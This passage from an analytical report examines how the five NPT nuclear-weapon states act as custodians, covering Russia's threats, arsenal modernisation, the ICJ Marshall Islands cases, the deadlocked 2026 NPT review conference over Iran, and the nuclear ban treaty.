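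Russia's defence of the Belarus deployment is stronger. The United States has long kept nuclear bombs in several NATO countries and trains allied pilots to deliver them. Washington argues that it retains control of the bombs unless war comes, so there is no transfer forbidden by the NPT. Russia and Belarus can make the same argument. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy considers both arrangements contrary to Articles I and II of the treaty. However, *Nuclear responsibilities and the NPT* (Dee, 2025) reports that Croatia described NATO's version as "responsible deterrence" at the treaty's 2025 preparatory meeting. A neutral government that objected to the Belarus deployment as nuclear sharing would have to object to NATO's arrangement as well. It could object to Russia alone on narrower grounds, such as the deployment's timing during an invasion or the promise Belarus had made at Budapest.

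### Did China and India restrain Russia?

China and India buy large amounts of Russian oil and did not join Western sanctions, so their opinion may have mattered more to Moscow than condemnation from Europe. On 26 October 2022 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. On 4 November Xi Jinping told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that the international community should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. In December William Burns, the director of the CIA, said he thought concerns raised by Xi and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, were having an effect on the Russians.

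The timing is at best weak evidence that Singh or Xi influenced Putin. Putin played down nuclear use on 27 October, the day after Singh's call but a week before Xi's public remarks, though Xi may have spoken to him privately before that. Washington had also warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences if it used a nuclear weapon. In November Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in reasonably good order, so a large force was no longer at risk of being trapped there. Any of these could explain why the danger receded, and Putin may never have intended to carry out the threat.

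In *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, Kühn (2025) reviewed the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons. Some focus on the drawbacks and military usefulness of using them, others on norms or institutions. He concluded that, without verifiable evidence, all of them can explain Russian restraint to some degree. China and India may therefore have prevented a nuclear strike, but this is unproven.

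The influence of China and India on Russia's other conduct is easier to judge, and it was small. On 21 March 2023 Xi and Putin signed a joint statement saying that nuclear-weapon states should not deploy nuclear weapons abroad. Four days later Putin announced that Russia would deploy them in Belarus. Russia adopted its new doctrine in 2024 and made further threats that year and later. At most, China and India helped limit how far Russia went.

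Neither country treated the threats as a reason to question Russia's role. They addressed their cautions to everyone, and they kept trading with Russia and meeting its leaders. That may have made Moscow more willing to listen, but it also meant that Russia faced almost no consequences for ignoring their cautions.

### An unfit custodian, or an unfit role

Britain came closest to denying Russia's role as a custodian of nuclear weapons. At the 2025 preparatory meeting, Dee reports, Britain called Russia an "irresponsible nuclear weapons state", which was a judgement on the state itself and not only on a particular threat. France also criticised Russia at the meeting, but did so by calling on it to live up to the responsibilities of a nuclear-weapon state by adhering fully to the January 2022 statement.

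Britain's actions were milder than its statements. It stayed in the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states while Russia coordinated them in 2023 and 2024, more than a year into the war. Nobody used the NPT to challenge Russia's legal status as a nuclear-weapon state, and the treaty offers no way to do so.

By late 2026 the United States was judging Russia very differently. Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown 'restraint' in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kushner, a US presidential envoy, said in a podcast interview that Putin had "showed restraint" and had agreed not to use nuclear weapons, which he called "a big thing". If Putin did promise this, it is welcome. But in 1994, in return for Ukraine giving up its nuclear arsenal, Russia had already promised not to use nuclear weapons against it, with one narrow exception. Kushner was giving Putin credit for repeating part of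 that assurance. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that American allies were uneasy about Trump's growing closeness to Putin.

In Vienna, Russia's threats were used to argue against all custodians of nuclear weapons. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told the ban treaty's members that deterrence is credible only if a state is ready to use its weapons. On this view, nuclear deterrence allows any leader who has the weapons to make a threat like Putin's, so replacing a reckless custodian with a careful one would not remove the danger. Supporters of deterrence can answer that the danger also depends on the leader's aims, and that NATO has not used its nuclear weapons to shield the annexation of a neighbour. That is a fair reply about the present, but it assumes that the other custodians will continue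 to have restrained leaders.

Austria and the other founders of the nuclear ban treaty had already rejected the great powers' claim to be custodians by 2017. The Russian threats later gave them a vivid example to support their position.

The threats and the invasion together often led countries that felt directly exposed to Russia to rely more heavily on another nuclear custodian, the United States. In May 2022 Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, whose members are protected by American nuclear weapons. Sweden had once belonged to the New Agenda Coalition, which pressed the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. Germany told the Vienna meeting that, "confronted with an openly aggressive Russia", it could not join the ban treaty.

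## Modernisation and growth of the five arsenals

Treaty exits and nuclear threats are usually the acts of one or two nuclear-weapon states, but all five are modernising their arsenals by replacing or upgrading warheads, missiles, submarines and bombers. Some are also enlarging their arsenals. A government that objects to this cannot cite any of the five as a responsible custodian. Its complaint is broader than those about the ABM Treaty or Ukraine, but each of the five can more easily ignore it because the others are doing much the same.

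### What the five have

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates how many warheads each country had in January 2026. Usable warheads are those on missiles, at bases with operational forces, or in storage for possible use.

| State | Usable, January 2025 | Usable, January 2026 | Retired, awaiting dismantling | Total, January 2026 |
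|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | – | 225 |

The world's nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads, less than a fifth of the mid-1980s total, which L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* puts at more than 70,000. But the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. The overall total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier.

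The five states had about 110 more usable warheads in January 2026 than a year before. Russia accounts for about 90 of these, but Kristensen and Korda attribute most of the Russian change to their revised estimate of its shorter-range weapons, so the total overstates the real growth. China's 20 extra warheads are the clearest case of an actual increase.

Such estimates are becoming harder to make. Britain announced in 2021 that it would no longer publish the size of its stockpile, and France made the same decision in March 2026. New START expired in February 2026, ending the official counts of deployed American and Russian long-range weapons.

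### Replacement, new types and larger numbers

The word "modernisation" covers changes that affect disarmament very differently. A country can replace an old weapon with a newer one that does the same job, add a kind of weapon it did not have before, or increase the number it holds.

The American Sentinel missile is mainly a replacement for the Minuteman III, a land-based intercontinental missile. The United States has 400 Minuteman IIIs, each now carrying one warhead. Sentinel is at least four years late, so the Minuteman III will stay in service until at least 2050 instead of retiring in the mid-2030s. The United States is also replacing its missile submarines and B-2 bombers. But the programme also adds a nuclear cruise missile for the navy, which has no such weapon now.

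Russia's Burevestnik is a new type of weapon, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Putin presented it in 2018, among other systems, as an answer to American missile defences. The missile had several catastrophic failures before October 2025, when Russia claims it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Kristensen and Korda think it is probably still years from deployment.

Most of Russia's other work replaces Soviet-era missiles and submarines. One replacement, the heavy Sarmat missile, is more than eight years behind schedule, and a failed test in 2025 damaged its launch site. In 2020 the United States predicted a large increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear warheads, but that increase has still not happened, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

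China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. It has built three large fields of missile silos in the north, and the Pentagon assessed in 2025 that more than 100 of them held missiles, though no public evidence shows that these missiles carry nuclear warheads. By January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but far fewer warheads. If it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, as some expect, it will still have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

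Britain and France have much smaller arsenals, but both have reversed earlier decisions to cut them. In 2010 Britain said it would reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think the stockpile never fell below about 225, and in 2021 the government raised the ceiling to 260. In 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, which will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998.

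President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would add warheads to its arsenal, but did not say how many. France also plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035.

The United States and Russia could put many more warheads on their missiles without building new ones. The United States has about 800 warheads for its 400 Minuteman missiles and keeps half of those warheads in storage. It also stores nearly half of its submarine warheads. New START's limits discouraged both countries from loading their stored warheads, but no treaty now prevents it.

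Costs are hard to compare because governments count different things. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a joint statement by dozens of campaigners and former officials, puts spending at tens of billions of dollars for each of the five, without specifying a period. The most detailed public figures are American. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, including running costs for existing weapons. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that Sentinel alone would cost about $141 billion, 81 percent more than originally projected.

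The Trump administration also wants to build Golden Dome, a missile defence system estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. The ABM Treaty prohibited this kind of nationwide defence. If the reasoning behind that treaty was right, Golden Dome will give Russia and China a reason to add warheads, whatever the United States does with its own.

### The dispute over testing

On 26 October 2025 Putin announced that the Burevestnik, a missile powered by a nuclear reactor, had made a long flight. Four days later Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear which foreign tests he meant. The Burevestnik flight did not involve a nuclear explosion, and the Soviet Union's last openly acknowledged explosive test was in 1990 and China's was in 1996.

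The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The 1996 test ban treaty allows countries to check a warhead's components in other ways, including plutonium experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. But Trump did not withdraw his statement, and on 5 November Putin asked Russian officials for proposals on possible preparations for a test.

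The United States then accused China of secretly carrying out a prohibited nuclear test, which China denies. Very small underground explosions can be difficult to detect or to tell from other events. The test ban treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspected site, but only once it is in force. That cannot happen until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States and China, so both governments have helped to prevent such inspections.

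By the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the United States had still not resumed explosive nuclear testing, though a senior official would not rule it out. Russia had said it would not test first. So far, leaders have changed what they say they might do.

Talk of new nuclear tests is still damaging. At the 2026 NPT review conference, Belgium said the promise of a test ban was "instrumental" in the success of the 1995 conference, which extended the NPT indefinitely (United Nations transcript, 2026). If Belgium is right, such talk puts in doubt part of what the non-nuclear-weapon states received in exchange for the extension.

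Belgium, which hosts American nuclear bombs, named Russia as having revoked its ratification of the test ban, but did not say who had made the "statements about the resumption of testing" it mentioned. Australia, another American ally, asked all the states concerned to refrain from tests of any yield. New Zealand also has a regional concern, because the United States, Britain and France all tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific.

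### The charge that modernisation breaks Article VI

The US Air Force wants its Sentinel missile to serve into the 2070s, a century after the NPT took effect. Critics argue that a government buying such a missile has decided not to disarm for at least two generations, and therefore cannot be pursuing in good faith the disarmament negotiations that Article VI requires.

The moral version of the charge is that renewing the arsenals is unfair to the non-nuclear-weapon states. They promised to do without nuclear weapons, and since 1995 that promise has had no end date. If the five keep renewing their arsenals, an arrangement that was supposed to be temporary becomes a permanent privilege. Chile told the 2026 conference that the 1995 extension did not legitimise "perpetually holding nuclear arsenals". Ireland (2026) objected to the suggestion of "indefinite possession" and said the promise of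 Article VI was in retreat.

It is harder to prove that modernisation breaches Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article obliges states to negotiate on disarmament, but it does not forbid them to replace a submarine in the meantime. A country can also scrap a new weapon long before it wears out, as the United States did under the INF Treaty when it destroyed missiles it had begun deploying only a few years earlier.

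But this defence depends on a negotiation, and the Arms Control Association's statement says that the five are not actively negotiating disarmament with one another. The United States has proposed talks among all five and says that it put concrete measures to the others in April 2026. The statement welcomes the idea but warns that it could become "a formula for further inaction", since the five have very different forces. Buying weapons meant to last fifty years does not by itself prove bad faith, but it is harder to explain when no talks are under way that might retire them sooner.

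### The Marshall Islands' cases

In April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed claims to try to get the International Court of Justice to settle the question. Three cases went forward, against Britain, India and Pakistan. Only the case against Britain rested on the NPT itself, because India and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

The claim against Britain went beyond its failure to negotiate. According to the World Future Council's *Q&A*, the Marshall Islands asked the judges to declare that Britain was also violating Article VI by improving its nuclear weapons and acting to maintain and modernise them "for the indefinite future". If the Court had agreed, the other four nuclear powers would have struggled to defend their own programmes.

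The Court never reached that question. It can decide a case only if the two countries were already in a legal dispute when one of them filed it. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) explains that Britain must have known, or could not have failed to know, that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of breaking the law. The judges went through the evidence for this and found all of it insufficient:

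- In September 2013 the Marshall Islands had urged all the nuclear-weapon states to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament. The Court read this as encouragement, not an accusation.
- In February 2014 it had told a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. But Britain did not attend, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong.
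- The two countries had voted differently on disarmament resolutions at the United Nations. Such resolutions often contain many separate proposals, so a vote does not show what a state thinks of each one.
- Britain was replacing its nuclear weapons while saying that it complied with the treaty. The Court accepted that conduct can help to show a disagreement, but only if the other side has made its accusation clear.

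The Court also held that filing the case could not itself create the dispute. The judges split eight to eight on the British case, and the president, Ronny Abraham, decided it with his casting vote. The votes on India and Pakistan were nine to seven, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. The ninth vote came from Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf, who found a dispute with Britain but none with India or Pakistan, because those two had consistently supported disarmament, as *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* explains.

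The judges from Britain, the United States, Russia, China, France and India all voted to dismiss the case against Britain, and every judge who voted the other way came from a country without nuclear weapons. The split looks bad, but judges do not represent their governments, and the Japanese and Italian judges also voted to dismiss. Abraham, the French judge, explained that he had once had reservations about the Court's approach to disputes but considered himself bound by its recent decisions. Yusuf objected that the majority had added a new requirement that a state be aware of the accusation.

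The judgment therefore supports neither side on modernisation. It left countries free to send Britain a formal accusation and then bring the case again. In 2017 Britain prevented this by excluding claims about nuclear weapons from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agreed to let the Court decide. A government can have good reasons to avoid litigation, but this change stops the Court from checking Britain's claim that it complies with Article VI.

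### Who objects to whose arsenal

New Zealand criticised all five states alike at the 2026 conference, saying that they were all modernising their arsenals, that some stockpiles appeared to be growing, and that implementation of Article VI was "moving backwards" in key respects. It warned that continued failure to disarm would eventually also weaken the treaty's barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons. The New Agenda Coalition (2026), of which New Zealand is a member, complained of the "rapid and opaque expansion of arsenals" without naming a country. Both were asking the five to carry out their duties, which is criticism rather than a refusal to recognise their role.

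The State of Palestine went further. It said that the conference could assess whether the nuclear-weapon states were acting responsibly, but that "the mere existence of nuclear weapons is irresponsible". On that view, no state can be an acceptable custodian, however few warheads it holds. The latest modernisation programmes cannot have caused this objection, because Palestine had joined the ban treaty years before.

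American allies were more selective in their criticism. Australia complained that "one state", clearly China, was rapidly and secretively expanding its arsenal while treating arms control talks as a matter for others. Belgium named China and called its build-up "unchecked and opaque". Neither mentioned in its speech that France had announced an increase less than two months before the conference opened. China's increase is larger and began earlier, but a government concerned only with whether arsenals were growing would have criticised both.

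China criticised the United States. Its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026) accused "a certain nuclear superpower" of spending enormous sums on modernising its forces and of seeking absolute strategic advantage, but did not mention that China was enlarging its own arsenal. Xu Feng, a Chinese diplomat, dismissed talk of a Chinese nuclear threat as groundless and ill-intentioned, according to CCTV's *UN-Nuclear Disarmament/Chinese Envoy* (2026).

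China acknowledges that it is modernising its arsenal. In *中国裁军事务大使沈健在 2026 年裁军谈判会议高级别周全会的发言*, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian (2026), told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the purpose was to protect China's security and maintain global strategic stability. The United States gives essentially the same justification for its own programme, which China condemns.

The best argument for China is that the United States has about six times as many usable warheads as it does, and Russia about seven times as many. China says that the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. That is a reasonable case for staying out of equal reductions but a much weaker one for growing, because Article VI applies to every party and each new Chinese silo gives American advocates of a larger arsenal another argument. China also asks all five states to declare that they do not seek to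 keep nuclear weapons permanently. Its own commitment to that goal would be more credible if it published how many weapons it plans to build.

Iran has used the strongest language but has not applied it consistently. In October 2025 its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the nuclear-weapon states were modernising "in material breach of their Treaty commitments" (Rahimi Majd, 2025, *Statement by Mr. Hassan Rahimi Majd*). By April 2026 Iran was accusing only the United States, Britain and France of starting a new modernisation race, leaving out Russia and China (Najafi, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*). The United States and Israel had by then attacked Iran twice within nine months, so Iran had its own reasons for choosing whom to accuse. Its complaint is better evidence of hostility to three governments than of a judgement about modernisation.

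### The custodians' replies

The United States told the 2026 conference that its modernisation was "primarily designed to replace aging systems" and keep the arsenal safe, secure and reliable. It contrasted this with Russian and Chinese conduct and promised "responsible behavior as a nuclear weapons state".

Old missiles and submarines do wear out, and the number of usable American warheads did not increase in 2025. But a country can deal with an unsafe old weapon by retiring it as well as by replacing it. The delays to Sentinel also suggest that replacing the Minuteman III was less urgent than supporters said, since the air force now plans to keep it in service until at least 2050. Kristensen and Korda note that, before approving Sentinel, officials dismissed alternatives that appeared workable and might have been much cheaper.

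Ageing explains even less of what the others are doing. It can account for Britain's new submarines, but not for its higher warhead ceiling or its air force's new role. Nor does it explain the French increase, the Burevestnik or China's silo fields.

Custodians also point to past reductions. The American delegate said that the United States had eliminated thousands of nuclear weapons since the 1990s, and the French delegate said that France had halved its arsenal and dismantled its land-based missiles and Pacific test site. These cuts were real, and critics who say Article VI has achieved nothing ignore them. But two months before the French delegate spoke, Macron had ordered an increase in France's arsenal. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states had agreed that reductions should be irreversible, and in its statement the Arms Control Association accuses France of violating that principle.

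The United States and Russia are also running out of retired warheads to dismantle. In 2025 the number awaiting dismantling fell by about 135 in the United States and 130 in Russia. At that pace Russia would finish in about eight years and the United States in about ten. After that, the world total could fall only if a country decided to give up warheads it now considers usable. SIPRI expects the total to start rising sooner, because dismantling is slowing while countries are deploying new weapons faster.

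Britain's delegate replied that progress on disarmament "will not be linear" and that Britain would pursue it in a way that responds to the security environment. France, too, blamed Russian and Chinese behaviour for its change of policy. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, so both can say they are waiting for a better moment without having broken the treaty. The New Agenda Coalition called such arguments "unconvincing" and at odds with history, but the history is mixed. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty while their countries still had tens of thousands of warheads, but relations were already improving.

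Britain also told the conference that transparency was "fundamental to effective disarmament", five years after it stopped publishing the size of its stockpile. The United States defended its record of openness by citing figures it released in September 2023.

The lack of a deadline for disarmament helps a country that is replacing weapons more than one that is adding them, because Article VI also calls for an early end to the arms race. A state that keeps its numbers level can argue that it is at least not adding to such a race. China cannot easily make that argument. France might answer that its increase is too small to count, but it has not said how many warheads it will add and no longer intends to publish the total.

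## How non-nuclear states responded: the 2026 NPT conference and the ban treaty

Non-nuclear-weapon states have protested against the custodians' conduct both inside and outside the NPT. At NPT review conferences they press the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their promises, and many also support the 2017 ban treaty. Both treaties came up for review in New York in 2026. The NPT conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row without one, and the ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December.

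### The quarrel over Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. They went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the strikes continued into April, the month the NPT conference opened. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, stresses in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that the facilities were under IAEA inspection.

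The dispute began on the first day. The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran as one of the conference's roughly three dozen vice-presidents, who have few real duties. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States led a long objection. Iran got the post, but four states formally dissociated themselves from its election. One was the United Arab Emirates, according to the transcript of the *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (United Nations, 2026).

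The American delegation wanted the final document to fault Iran, and Iran wanted it to condemn the attacks. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, initially tried to include something for each. His first draft noted "the grave concerns expressed at the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities". The United States opposed the sentence, and Viet replaced it with an appeal to all states not to attack nuclear facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Iran complained that the new text no longer mentioned the attacks on its facilities.

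Viet also cut the passages about Iran's failure to meet its inspection duties, until only one paragraph remained. It expressed concern about non-compliance in general and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Viet put only this paragraph of the final draft in brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on.

Although Iran had already promised in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, it objected to the line because the final draft named no other country in this way. The word "never" also goes further than the treaty, which lets any party withdraw on three months' notice. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the reference, while Iran refused it and still wanted the attacks mentioned.

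### Why the attacks counted against a custodian

A non-nuclear-weapon state accepts inspections so that other countries do not have to guess what it is doing. If the inspectors find a problem, the IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. In Iran's case, the United States, one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, and Israel, a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty, bombed the nuclear sites instead of relying on this process. Some delegations made this point during the first week of the conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*.

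Other governments could reasonably conclude that accepting inspections does not protect a country from attack, even by a state that demands those inspections. The comparison with North Korea makes this worse, because North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not suffered a similar attack.

The strikes also damaged the IAEA's inspections. The agency tracks nuclear material by measuring it, sealing it and watching it with cameras. Rauf writes that the attacks broke the agency's continuity of knowledge, so it could no longer be sure how much material Iran had or where it was. The United States justifies its privileges partly by its work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but by attacking Iran it made that spread harder to detect.

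The United States defended the strikes by pointing to Iran's record. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties the day before the first Israeli strikes. In New York, the American delegate said that Iran had enriched uranium "to levels with no civilian purpose", and Britain said that it had failed to cooperate fully with inspectors for more than two decades. An American official can argue that custodians have a duty to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and that the strikes fulfilled it. But a finding by the IAEA's board does not authorise anyone to use force. A government could believe that Iran was cheating and still object to one custodian taking it upon itself to judge Iran and enforce the rules.

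States' positions largely followed their political alignments. According to Rauf, the Arab Group and most non-Western parties supported language against the attacks, while Western governments rejected it and asked Iran to cooperate with inspectors. The Gulf states, which had their own quarrel with Iran, exchanged sharp replies with it on the conference floor.

Many of the same Western governments condemned Russia for seizing the Zaporizhzhia power station, which is also under inspection. The cases do differ, since Russia seized the Ukrainian plant as part of an invasion and nobody had found Ukraine in breach of its inspection duties. Still, a government concerned only with keeping inspected nuclear sites out of war would have criticised both Russia and the United States.

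### How the conference failed

On the morning of 22 May, Viet told the conference that his latest draft could not win consensus, and suspended the meeting for more talks. That evening he announced that he would not put the text forward for adoption. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, explains that if Viet had done so, either Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, would have had to block it in front of the whole conference.

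Viet could therefore tell reporters that "no one" had blocked consensus. He also called the line about Iran "a very important reason" for the failure. The American delegate blamed Iran outright, saying that his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the other members hostage. The closing statements appear in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

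The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving the review process as a separate decision. The section would have created a modest form of accountability by requiring the nuclear-weapon states to discuss their national reports with the other parties at the next review conference. Japan agreed with the proposal, but China objected to picking out parts of a package, and Russia also opposed the idea. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran among those who blocked it.

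Chatham House identifies the conflict over Iran as the primary cause of the conference's failure, and Flatoff and Kimball report no middle ground between Washington and Tehran. None of the accounts describes a government refusing the text because it did too little on disarmament, so it would be wrong to call the failure a revolt over that issue. The New Agenda Coalition, which had complained loudly about Article VI, said afterwards that many non-nuclear-weapon states had shown "considerable flexibility".

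Agreement was not certain even without the Iranian dispute. Japan, South Korea and several European countries were unhappy that Viet had dropped paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected to them. Elbahtimy thinks other differences could also have blocked the draft, and noticed that many of the NPT's traditional supporters had become indifferent to it. *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026), a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, also reported that many delegations had concerns about the text. The draft's weak disarmament language does not explain why Viet withheld it, though it may explain why so few governments fought to save the document.

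*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. That is sensible advice for a chairman, but a nuclear-weapon state was directly involved in each case, so following it would also keep some of the custodians' most serious misconduct off the agenda. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which was aimed largely at Israel. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over its occupation of a Ukrainian power station. In 2026 the United States wanted the conference document to name a country that it had itself bombed.

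### What the final draft left out

The drafts gave the non-nuclear-weapon states better grounds for complaint than the final deadlock did. Viet's text shrank from 13 pages in the first version to eight in the last. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, even though they disagreed about much else.

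| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent possession | The treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession | Removed |
| Modernisation | Criticism of arsenals being upgraded and enlarged | Removed |
| New START | Call for a successor | Removed |
| Nuclear sharing | Note that discussion of it continues | Removed |
| Test ban | Support for its entry into force | Kept, with a call for nuclear-weapon states to ratify |
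| Reports by the five | Interactive discussion in every review cycle | Private discussion, in the next cycle only |

The test ban is the exception. The United States tried to remove language supporting it, and the large majority of states that favour the ban kept it in. But Rauf notes that a separate passage recognising a norm against nuclear testing was dropped.

Many states had wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to resume disarmament negotiations urgently, but the final draft called for "constructive dialogue". It said this dialogue "could facilitate future arms control discussions", which might in turn help progress towards disarmament. Mexico objected that dialogue among nuclear-armed states is not a disarmament measure and may even make stability based on nuclear weapons look ideal.

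The New Agenda Coalition was fairly restrained in its criticism of the five nuclear-weapon states, which had spent four weeks weakening the text. It said that it had expected more flexibility from them, but it still asked them for "collective, constructive and bold leadership".

### "Not the nuclear disarmament treaty"

Rauf reports that the American delegate, in closing, pointed to the NPT's name and said it was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty". If so, the United States, as a custodian of nuclear weapons, came close to disowning its commitment to pursue disarmament in front of states that had kept their own commitment not to acquire those weapons.

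Rauf's account is the only source for the remark. The official video page for the closing session, the United Nations' *(17th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), has no transcript. The UN's written summary of that session quotes the American delegate at some length but does not include the remark. Summaries leave things out, so the omission does not show that Rauf misheard, but the quotation should be treated with some caution.

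The remark Rauf attributes to the American delegate also conflicts with what American officials said elsewhere. Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, told delegates on 1 May that Article VI was "unambiguous" and "not a selective obligation". Two days after the conference, the State Department listed nuclear disarmament first among the treaty's three pillars, according to TASS. Even if the delegate did make the remark, he was probably making a jibe about priorities, not stating a new legal position.

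Canada, an American ally, rejected that framing and asked the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word", Rauf writes. It said they bore the main responsibility for restoring the treaty's credibility. Other governments made the same case, though not necessarily in reply to the American delegate. South Africa pointed out that the 1995 extension had not given the five a right to keep nuclear weapons forever. Malaysia said they seemed to be trying "to normalise their indefinite possession". Austria complained that the debate focused heavily on the security of the nuclear-weapon states and neglected everyone else's.

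Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, said after the closing session that non-proliferation and disarmament were "two sides of the same coin", and that it was wrong for the five nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their promises if the five did not.

### From humanitarian conferences to a ban

Many governments had been looking for another route to disarmament for more than a decade. In 2010 the NPT parties expressed deep concern, by consensus, about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway followed up by inviting governments to Oslo in March 2013 to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do. Mexico held a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held a third, attended by 158 states, in Vienna that December.

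Doctors, relief agencies and scientists told the delegates that no country or international body could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion in a populated area. They also discussed accidents and false alarms. These findings changed the argument about custodians. People who debate responsible possession argue about which governments can be trusted with the weapons and how they should behave. But if nobody could cope with the results of a single mistake, even a careful custodian endangers countries that never agreed to the risk.

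All five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from Oslo and Nayarit, but the United States and Britain went to Vienna. Austria pledged there to work to "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons, and more than 120 governments later supported the pledge. International law already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear weapons.

The failure of the 2015 NPT conference strengthened the case for negotiating outside the NPT. In October 2016 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to begin negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained. Because the Assembly does not need consensus, these five states could not block the talks as they could at an NPT conference, and all five refused to attend.

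The talks on the ban treaty took place in March, June and July 2017. On 7 July, 122 states voted to adopt it. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth state ratified it.

At the 2026 NPT conference, Thailand pointed out that the ban treaty's 99 supporters make up a majority of NPT parties. That figure includes states that have signed but not yet ratified the treaty. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined it.

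### How the ban treaty denies the role

Under Article 1 of the ban treaty, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A party also may not help anyone else do these things or let another country station nuclear weapons on its territory. If the host countries joined, the rule on stationing would end the American deployments in Europe and the Russian one in Belarus.

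Unlike the NPT, the ban treaty has no category of states that are allowed to have nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that wants to join must either destroy its weapons first or, on joining, take them off operational status immediately and destroy them under a plan with a deadline.

The ban treaty is the third level of refusal, because it rejects the role of nuclear custodian itself. A country with a small, well-guarded arsenal and a no-first-use policy would break the treaty, as would one that regularly threatens its neighbours. The treaty leaves nuclear-armed states with one special duty: any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to help affected member states care for victims and clean up contaminated land.

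The custodians' conduct is still among the reasons for the treaty. In the preamble, the parties say they are concerned by "the slow pace of nuclear disarmament" and by continued reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines. They also call programmes to produce, maintain and modernise the weapons a waste of economic and human resources. A government could therefore support the ban because it thinks nuclear weapons are wrong in anyone's hands, or because it has lost patience with the five nuclear-weapon states, and it does not have to say which reason persuaded it.

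### The custodians' reply

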